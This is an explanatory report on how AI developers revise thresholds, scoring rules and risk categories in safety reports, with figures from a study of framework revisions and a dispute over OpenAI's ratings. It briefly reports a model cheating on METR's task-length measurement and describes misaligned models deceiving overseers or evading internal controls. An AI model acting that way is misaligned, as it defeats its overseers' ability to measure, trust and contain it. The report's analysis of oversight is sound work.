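# Approval requirements and penalties for changing safety-relevant figures in AI developers' regulatory reports

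## What are safety-relevant figures, and how can they be changed?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they usually test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They compare the results with thresholds they have set themselves, give the model a risk category such as "High" or "Critical", and report the outcome to the public and, in some places, to regulators. A safety-relevant figure is any test result, threshold or risk category in those reports that a safeguard or a regulator's decision depends on.

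These figures can change even when the model does not. If a developer moves a threshold, repairs a test or reinterprets the definition of a category, a model classified as needing extra protection may lose that classification. Some of these changes correct real mistakes, but others could serve only to release a product sooner, and an outsider may be unable to tell the difference. Policymakers therefore have to decide whether a developer should need a regulator's agreement before making such a change, how to detect changes made without it, and what penalty would deter them.

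### From a test to a risk category

A developer's safety framework is a published document that sets out its capability thresholds, the tests for them and what follows when a model crosses one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it must add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers the frameworks of twelve companies. Most describe their thresholds in words, while xAI and Magic rely on benchmark numbers. In principle a developer could set limits on risk itself, meaning the probability and size of harm, but Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, explains that nobody can yet estimate these reliably for frontier AI. Ability is easier to measure, but it is only a proxy for risk, because the harm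 a model does also depends on who uses it and how.

No test directly measures a threshold like "meaningful assistance to a novice", so developers pick tests that stand in for it and set a pass mark for each. OpenAI sets these pass marks in advance, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them "indicative thresholds".

Capture-the-flag challenges are a common test of hacking ability. The tester hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or server, and the model must exploit that weakness to retrieve it. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2, its December 2025 model, a Linux machine with common hacking tools and software for running commands. The model made 16 attempts at each challenge, and OpenAI scored the results using pass@12, which counts the challenges solved in at least one of 12 attempts. OpenAI then compared the total with its pass mark.

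A category usually rests on several such comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists four tests for the High threshold in biology. On virology questions, the best of the new models scored 55.5%, above the pass mark of 31%. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the best score was 43.5%, below the pass mark of 54%. Scores exceeded the pass mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated the models as High as a precaution. Under the company's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence, such as expert testing, rather than applying a formula. It then advises the company's leadership, which decides.

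A category triggers safeguards. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs such protections even during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

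The figures appear in several documents. The thresholds are in the safety framework, while the test results and the category go into a system card, a technical report that the developer publishes with the model. There are also versions for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for a Safety and Security Model Report under the European Union's code of practice and a Transparency Report under California law. It also sorts models into Tiers 1 to 3, and its cyber Tier 2 repeats much of the wording of the High category. The same judgement about a model can therefore appear under different names in different documents, and when one document is changed, the others might not be updated on the same day.

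A higher category can also cost a developer money and delay its work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model then in preparation. Eleven days later OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for models meant for release, a hold on the largest planned training run, and security work that had brought "great cost and delays". The new monitoring used roughly 20% of the computing power it covered. A security incident involving the company Hugging Face had prompted some of these measures, so the rating was not the only cause. OpenAI still released Astra on September 3, with a *Safety overview* (2026), as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It has since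 rated two more models Critical, the GPT-6.2 pair whose ratings the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But the expense and delays give a developer racing a competitor a reason to prefer the lower category when a result is close.

### One invented model and five changes

In this invented example, a developer's framework rates a model "High" in cyber ability if it solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks, where a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The developer may not sell a High model without real-time monitoring for misuse. A new model solves 63 tasks, so it is rated High. Each change below removes the rating or its effect without changing the model.

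| What the developer changes | New state of affairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | The pass mark rises from 60 to 65 | 63 falls short: not High |
| The set of tasks | Eight tasks, all of which the model solved, drop out because they had leaked into its training data | 55 of 92, or 59.8%: not High |
| The scoring rule | The average attempt counts, where before it was the best of five | About 45 of 100: not High |
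| The meaning of "High" | The category now also requires a second ability, such as moving through a network undetected | 63 passes, but the model lacks the second ability: not High |
| The consequence | High no longer triggers monitoring | Still High, but on sale without monitoring |

Raising the threshold is the easiest of these changes to spot, at least when the pass mark is a published number. Even then, the developer can choose how to derive that number. For a 60-question biology test, OpenAI reported two marks based on human experts: 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers taken together, and 63%, the score for an individual expert at the 80th percentile. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used the 80% mark for this test and 80th-percentile marks for the other three tests. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had scored 65% before any adjustment for questions it refused to answer, which is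 above the 63% mark but well below the 80% mark.

The scoring rule can matter more than anything else in the table. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. Scoring the average attempt instead of any success in five lowers its result by 18.5 points, and a drop of that size takes the invented model from 63 tasks to about 45. Either rule can be reasonable, because an attacker who can keep retrying needs only one success, while one who must stay unnoticed needs reliability. OpenAI used both rules for GPT-5.2. It credited any success in 12 attempts on the capture-the-flag challenges, and scored single attempts on a test of attacks against web applications, where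 it wanted to measure consistency.

The same experiments help show how much a three-task margin matters. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of the same unaltered agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores on a 100-task test would normally vary more than scores on a 500-task test. Scores of 63% and 59.8% could easily come from two runs of the same model, yet under the framework only the first counts as dangerous.

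A developer can reinterpret a risk category without changing any numbers. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High cyber ability if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI argued from past incidents that both abilities require the same three skills, and concluded that excelling on all three of its cyber tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for the rating. That reasoning may well be sound, but someone who only checked scores against pass marks would not see how much the rating depended on the interpretation.

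OpenAI's framework already lets the company loosen the requirements that follow from a model's rating without changing the rating itself. It may do so if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

The remaining change, dropping the eight leaked tasks, is the hardest to judge because it may be right. If the answers were in the model's training data, its success on those tasks shows memory, and 55 of 92 is the better estimate of how it would do against a system it has never seen. The score alone cannot show whether that happened. Models tend to solve leaked tasks, so it is not necessarily suspicious that the model solved all eight, even though that would happen only about once in fifty times if eight tasks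 were drawn at random from the hundred. An honest search for leaks and a dishonest search for convenient deletions would produce much the same list. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how the developer looked for leaks, whether it also checked the 37 tasks the model failed, and whether it started looking before or after it saw the score.

### Honest reasons for revising a figure

Safety tests sometimes break or are hard to set up. OpenAI repaired two of its simulated-network scenarios between one release and the next, and it ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in its web-application test because the other six were hard to set up on its systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in the hardest test of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave models more access at the start than the researchers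 intended. The next version of that test will have one starting point outside the network and one inside. If a later model fails from the outside, that will not show that it is weaker than the models that succeeded from the inside.

Tests also become obsolete quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's models went from 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 to 76% in November. A pass mark of 60% would have seemed far off in August, but the models would have exceeded it by November. By July 2026 most of the company's original challenges no longer distinguished between strong models, so OpenAI switched to a harder set that an earlier model had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, scored 96.7% on that set. The UK institute spent five months building its hardest test and predicted that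 no model released in 2026 would beat it, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

Replacing worn-out tasks is good practice, but if the new tasks are harder and the pass mark stays at the same percentage, any given model scores lower. A model can then lose a rating because the test improved, just as it could if the threshold were raised. This did not affect the ratings of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, which all exceeded the High mark on the harder set.

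Some figures also depend on methods that researchers are still working out. For example, they have to decide how to score a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question, which shows caution but may hide knowledge. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the biology test, or 83.8% if refusals count as correct answers, and the pass mark of 80% lies between the two. OpenAI now reports both versions of the score. Researchers also have to decide how to score cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model broke the rules. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the result as about 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. There is a rationale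 for either method, so a developer free to pick one after seeing the results could choose the figure that suited it.

Revisions like these often leave a test's name unchanged. *sudo L7* (2026) describes an ordinary case, a coding benchmark with no safety rating at stake. After its launch, about half of the task requests were reworded, mostly for tone, the grading instructions were tidied, and one attempt graded three times was replaced by three attempts graded once each. The scores also changed. A footnote discloses all of this, but many readers of a score won't look for it. OpenAI similarly warns that readers should generally not compare its latest scores on tests for forbidden content with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change over time.

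### The ladder of controls

Rules on changing these figures can vary in strictness. Five levels cover most of the possibilities, and the eight leaked tasks show how the levels differ.

1. Free change. The developer alters the figure and owes nobody an account. The invented model goes on sale at 59.8%, without monitoring, and the regulator may never hear about the eight tasks.
2. Later notice. The change takes effect at once and the developer reports it afterwards. With a limit of 30 days, the model could be on the market for a month before the regulator learns why it is not High.
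3. Prior notice. The developer tells the regulator a set time before the change takes effect, and the regulator may object in that time. If it stays silent, the change goes through.
4. Prior approval. The change has no effect until the regulator agrees. The score remains 63 and the monitoring requirement remains in force for as long as the decision takes.
5. Outright ban. Nobody may alter the figure, perhaps for a fixed period or for any model already tested. Convenient deletions become impossible, and so does the removal of eight tasks that really had leaked.

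When a regulator is slow or short of staff, a developer that only has to give prior notice can still make its change, while one that needs prior approval has to wait. OpenAI promises notice after a change to its governance framework, with a changelog published within 30 days of a material update. California's law on frontier AI is similar.

Any rung above free change needs a test of which changes count, because no regulator would want to approve every corrected typing error. A material change is one large enough to alter what a commitment requires or which risk category a model falls into. All five changes in the table qualify. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives a more detailed test for the commitments in safety frameworks. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the wording binds, what the developer will disclose, or what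 follows from a result. By the stricter of Zhu's two counts, developers have failed to identify most such changes in their own accounts.

Those accounts take different forms. A changelog is the developer's written description of what it changed between two versions of a document, so it includes only what the developer thought worth mentioning. A redline is a copy of the document with every alteration marked, including any the changelog omits, but readers have to work out which ones matter. When a method changes, the developer can also report results under the old and new methods side by side for a period, which is called parallel running. The invented developer would then publish both 63 of 100 and 55 of 92, and the rule would have to specify which figure decides whether the monitoring stays on.

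## How have developers revised their thresholds so far?

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, and by July 2026 seven of them had issued at least one new version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. The fullest record of these changes is *Silent Revision*, a study that Zhu, a University of Oxford researcher, released in September 2026. It measures how much a reader could learn about each revision from the developer's own account, and whether revisions tend to tighten or loosen commitments.

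### How the study counts changes

Zhu collected 43 framework versions, including files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Zhu also used nine related documents to help check whether a missing commitment had been dropped or only moved. Zhu traced 12 of the collection's 19 pairs of consecutive versions in full. Anthropic had published redlines for five of the other seven.

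Zhu's study counts commitments, which are statements that bind a developer to some practice, however loosely. Zhu compared each commitment in the older version with the newer version and recorded whether it had stayed the same, become stronger, become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Adding the commitments that appeared only in the newer version brought the total to 710 entries. Under the study's six-part test, replacing "will" with "may" is a material change, but rewording a promise at the same strength is not. A change that strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another counts as a weakening.

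The next step was to compare each material change with what the developer had published about the revision. A change is "announced" if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the substance or direction of the change. It is "silent" if the account does not mention it at all. Two rates follow:

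- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with an account of what changed. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 252 ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

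A change at Microsoft is an example of the third kind of case that falls between the two measures. Microsoft used to promise to discuss explicitly every six months how its framework might need to improve, and in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog lists "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers would know that the timing had somehow changed, but they would have to compare the two texts to learn that the interval had doubled.

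If a whole section of a framework counts as announced whenever the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Which way the changes went

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Excluding changes that went both ways, the share is 70%. Neither figure includes the 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. These counts can't show whether a framework became safer overall, because they give a promise to stop training the same weight as a promise to hold a meeting.

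Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict measure, they failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). By the lenient measure, the gap almost disappears, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Developers apparently mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe weakenings more vaguely.

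| Revision | Developer's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Existing commitments changed: share weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (Oct 2024) | Itemised changelog | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (Feb 2026) | Announcement | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (Apr 2025) | Itemised changelog | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
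| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (Sep 2025) | Announcement | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (Apr 2026) | Itemised changelog | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (Apr 2026) | Itemised changelog | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (Feb 2026) | Itemised changelog | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (Jul 2026) | Announcement | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
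| xAI, first to second draft (Feb 2025) | None | 1 | – | – | 1 of 1 |
| xAI, second draft to Aug 2025 | None | 34 | – | – | 63% |
| xAI, Aug to Dec 2025 | None | 9 | – | – | 1 of 4 |
| xAI, Dec 2025 to Jun 2026 | None | 44 | – | – | 71% |

Changes to thresholds and testing triggers were the least likely to go completely unmentioned. In revisions that came with an account, 18% of the 60 such changes went unmentioned, compared with 41% of changes to test methods. The strict rates were closer, at 60% and 72%, and Zhu did not test the differences between categories and draws no conclusion from them. But the pattern would make sense, because a threshold is the most prominent part of a framework and fewer readers look at how the developer runs the tests.

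### Google DeepMind and the missing "2x"

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and one of them covers models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, a model reached this level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the model must have "been used" in this way, and progress must be substantially faster than "historical rates".

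An outsider with data on AI progress could have checked the older wording, at least roughly, by seeing whether the pace had doubled since 2020–2024. The newer wording has no number or fixed period, so the company has much more room to decide what qualifies. Removing the word "can" may matter even more, although commentary has focused on the number. A model can no longer reach the level through its ability alone, because somebody must first have used it to accelerate research.

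Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance. Zhu classifies the change as partially announced, because a reader would learn that definitions had changed but probably would not guess that one had lost its number. The loss of the "2x" is arguably immaterial, because it was only an example and, under the study's own rules, changes to examples do not count if they leave the rule intact. That argument does not apply to the change of baseline or the removal of "can".

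Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries, and compared versions for the two developers that revised theirs during the work, Google DeepMind and xAI. They found several other losses of precision in version 3.0:

- Google DeepMind merged two cyber thresholds, which had included quantitative benchmarks, into one general definition.
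- It had promised to update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, and now wrote that it "may" do so if necessary.
- It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".
- It allowed itself to weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves. They complain that outsiders cannot tell an honest adjustment from a retreat without a changelog that gives reasons.

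The next revision, version 3.1 from April 2026, mostly strengthened Google DeepMind's commitments. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. Of the 16 existing commitments that changed, ten became stronger and six weaker. By Zhu's strict measure, Google DeepMind clearly announced eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings.

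### Anthropic's rewrites

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it more often than any other developer has revised its own policy. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's list of versions had nine entries, the latest being version 3.4 from July. Anthropic published redlines for five of the eight revisions, but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites. (The text of Zhu's study gives five of seven, but its table lists eight revisions.) No other developer publishes redlines.

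Version 2.0, from October 2024, relaxed several rules that Anthropic had found hard to follow. The company had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Because its most accurate tests changed often, it wrote, requiring a general argument that a model was far from a threshold was more practical than having its board approve the tests beforehand. Anthropic did not mention in its account of the changes that a commitment to pause training or delay release when safeguards fell behind had become a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

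A developer can publish a redline and still loosen a rule just as it is about to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections, for the first time. That same month, with a redline and an explanation, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. These are people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so theft by a few employees would add little to it.

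#### From version 2.2 to version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The higher one was a roughly 1,000-fold increase within one year in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold was about two years' growth (35 × 35) in one year.

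Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has only one such threshold, which a model reaches if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This keeps the idea of the earlier, higher threshold but drops the 1,000-fold figure. The policy also drops the threshold based on an entry-level researcher. A new category for AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage covers much of the same danger, but it has no comparable test of ability.

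Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. This difficulty is a respectable reason to replace a threshold, but a company would also most want to drop a threshold when it is struggling to show that its model hasn't crossed it. The published documents are compatible with either motive. Anthropic has continued its reports on sabotage risk, and under version 3.0 it must publish a broader risk report every three to six months.

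The consequences changed as well. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause the training until that security was in place and, in an extreme case, delete the model's weights. In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to delete weights, and it promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

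Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
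- One company might be unable to meet the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if a cautious company stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it applies mainly to the promises to pause and gives little reason to make a threshold less precise. Stelling and colleagues still cite this revision as an example of good disclosure, because Anthropic publicly explained why it had dropped those promises.

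The published explanation ran to more than 14,000 words, but Zhu found that Anthropic had not clearly announced 58 of the 86 material changes and had not mentioned 27 of them at all. One of the 27 was the removal of a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards in future. Its only entry was the ability to greatly enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks, and version 3.0 sets no threshold for cyberattacks in its place.

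#### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic said that version 3.1, from April 2026, made two minor clarifications and some style edits, with no significant change in substance. Zhu checked this revision separately to test whether a redline reveals every change, and found five material changes, four of which weakened commitments. The redline marked all five, but someone who read only Anthropic's written accounts would have missed one and learned only the general subject of another. The redline was also limited, because Anthropic nowhere stated whether those two changes made the commitment stronger or weaker.

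In version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.0 had required a model to give significant help towards weapons with effects "far beyond" those of COVID-19. The new threshold is easier to reach in one respect, because effects comparable to COVID-19 are enough, but harder in another, because the model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Whether a model is more or less likely to cross the new threshold depends on the model, and readers can't work it out from the stated reason.

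The research threshold changed again in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so if the normal rate were 9-fold a year, the doubled rate would be about 81-fold. Anthropic explained that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

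This was Anthropic's fifth definition of the threshold since it introduced the first in October 2024. The company's separate compliance framework, written for regulators, has its own version of the threshold. Anthropic updated that document to match version 3.4 on July 24, sixteen days after the new policy took effect. It has withdrawn the compliance framework's three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check its published summary of what changed.

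### Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI

Meta made one of the largest changes to what happens when a model reaches a risk threshold. Its old framework ruled out releasing a model that reached the "high" threshold. Since April 2026, Meta may release such a model if it has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta disclosed this plainly in its changelog, as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In the same revision, Meta added 57 commitments, more than any other developer has added in a single revision.

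An earlier change at Meta was much harder to notice. In March 2025 the company replaced the version 1.1 file with another that had the same version number, so a reader who had saved the first would have had no reason to download the second. Meta had deleted a few words from the statement of scope. The framework still covered models that exceed the most capable existing ones, but no longer those that only match them. Zhu found nine replacements of this kind across all developers. Most corrected typing errors or links, and only Meta's contained material changes.

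Microsoft's changelog was the least informative by both of Zhu's measures, with six items for 21 material changes. Naver dropped its rule to reassess a system whenever the system's performance increased sixfold, and announced the change in a press release.

xAI is the only developer that revised its framework and published no account of any kind, and it did so four times. The August 2025 revision removed a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in many places, and that a promise to notify law enforcement immediately had become a statement that it may notify them. xAI has also dropped one of the benchmark numbers on which it based its thresholds. Until June 2026 xAI required a model to be dishonest in less than half of cases on a test called MASK, but its framework now refers to "systemic risk acceptance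 criteria" and gives no figure for that test.

### How reliable the counts are

The weakest point in Zhu's method is the coding. The first round and all the repeat rounds were done by Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the developers under study. Zhu reviewed the disputed entries and made the final decisions, but no second person coded anything independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

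Most of the disagreement was about the line between "announced" and "partially announced", but the line between partial announcement and no announcement also moved. During the last two rounds of checking, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that developers fail to announce most material changes clearly is therefore fairly stable, but the share they do not mention at all is much less certain.

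The small number of revisions limits the other findings. Zhu tested the gap between weakenings and strengthenings as though every change were independent, although changes in the same revision share authors and a changelog. The gap has the same direction in seven of the eight revisions with an account, which is suggestive evidence. If the direction were random, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in fourteen, and in four of the seven revisions the comparison is based on four or fewer strengthenings.

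Itemised changelogs did slightly better than announcements, with strict rates of 61% and 70%, but with eight revisions the difference could easily be chance. Zhu also reports that developers who list more items leave less unannounced, but that relationship nearly disappears once the number of items is compared with the number of changes. The version 3.1 redline is a better argument for Zhu's proposed requirement to list every change, though it is a single case.

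The same caution applies to comparing revisions before and after January 2026, when California's law on frontier AI began requiring developers to publish a justification for material changes. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. But the two groups contain different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, and OpenAI only in the earlier one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, but Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The comparison therefore cannot show that the law made disclosure worse, or that it had no effect.

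There is also no equivalent study of another industry, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high. Banks or drug companies might do no better if someone compared their internal policies line by line. Omitting a change from a changelog does not prove an intention to hide it. People who write changelogs tend to describe the themes they had in mind, and may overlook changes to individual commitments. Zhu argues that this would not explain why weakenings are less visible than other changes, and that organisations generally present what they add more readily than what they give up. Even so, they could do this without deciding to conceal anything, if the people writing the changelog are proud of the new parts.

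Finally, Zhu examined frameworks but not system cards, where OpenAI, for example, publishes its pass marks, choice of tasks and scoring rules. A developer that does this could change any of them, and thereby a model's rating, without changing the frameworks Zhu studied.

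## What happened when OpenAI's risk ratings were disputed?

Critics challenged OpenAI's use of its own risk categories twice in 2026. In February they said the company had skipped a safeguard that goes with a High rating, and in July they said it had a model that met its definition of Critical. Both disputes were about the meaning of existing wording in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company had not edited the framework since April 2025, so a comparison of versions like Zhu's would have found no changes.

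### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cyber ability. The model was also the first to exceed the pass marks on all three of the company's cyber tests. It improved most clearly on simulated networks, completing 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule this out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

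The framework sets four requirements for models with a High cyber rating. One is protection against misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. This requirement concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, because a model skilled at hacking might get around the controls meant to contain it inside the company's network. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, said OpenAI had released the model without these protections.

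OpenAI came close to conceding the facts. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. It argued that the requirement did not apply. In a system card note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and gave what it called the intended meaning.

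| Text | Wording | Is autonomy a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for High cyber ability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment ... for large-scale internal deployment" | Not mentioned |
| Framework, description of the risk, in the next column | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass controls could undermine OpenAI's handling of all other risks | Part of the danger described |
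| Framework, separate table, entry for long-range autonomy | A model with High or Critical ability in any main category needs a "misalignment" safeguards report | Unclear |
| System card, February 2026 | The safeguards are needed when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Yes |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI took the phrase "in conjunction with" from the description of the risk and applied it to the safeguard. This reading has some basis, because the danger a rule is meant to prevent is a reasonable guide to its scope. But the list of safeguards includes its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", so its drafters could have added one about autonomy if they had wanted one.

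The entry in the separate table can support either side. Taken literally, it requires a report on misalignment for every High model, including the earlier GPT-5 models that OpenAI had already treated as High in biology. But the entry is about long-range autonomy, and if it therefore applies only to models with that ability, it supports OpenAI.

Another passage in the framework is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists arguments that OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that a lack of autonomy was meant to be a way of satisfying the requirement, backed by evidence in a safeguards report, and not a reason to skip the report.

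The difference matters because OpenAI had little evidence about autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown this ability on those substitutes and that internal experts agreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. For hacking ability, by contrast, OpenAI assumed that the model was High because it could not rule this out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

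Most of the outside readers who commented publicly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. However, some evidence supports OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. A post about the April 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber ability but qualifies this with "probably".

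Even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the first model to which the clause could apply. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Drafting notes from 2025 would be better evidence of what OpenAI originally intended than a statement made when the safeguard was due, but OpenAI cited none in the system card. It promised to make the meaning clearer in future versions of the framework, but in mid-August, six months later, it was still describing the next revision as future work.

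The dispute also raised a legal question, because California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. OpenAI has two frameworks, and it names the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. The governance document does not list safeguards for cyber Tier 2, its counterpart to High. If it was already in force in February, the disputed clause may not have been legally binding. The document is undated, so its text does not show whether it was in force then.

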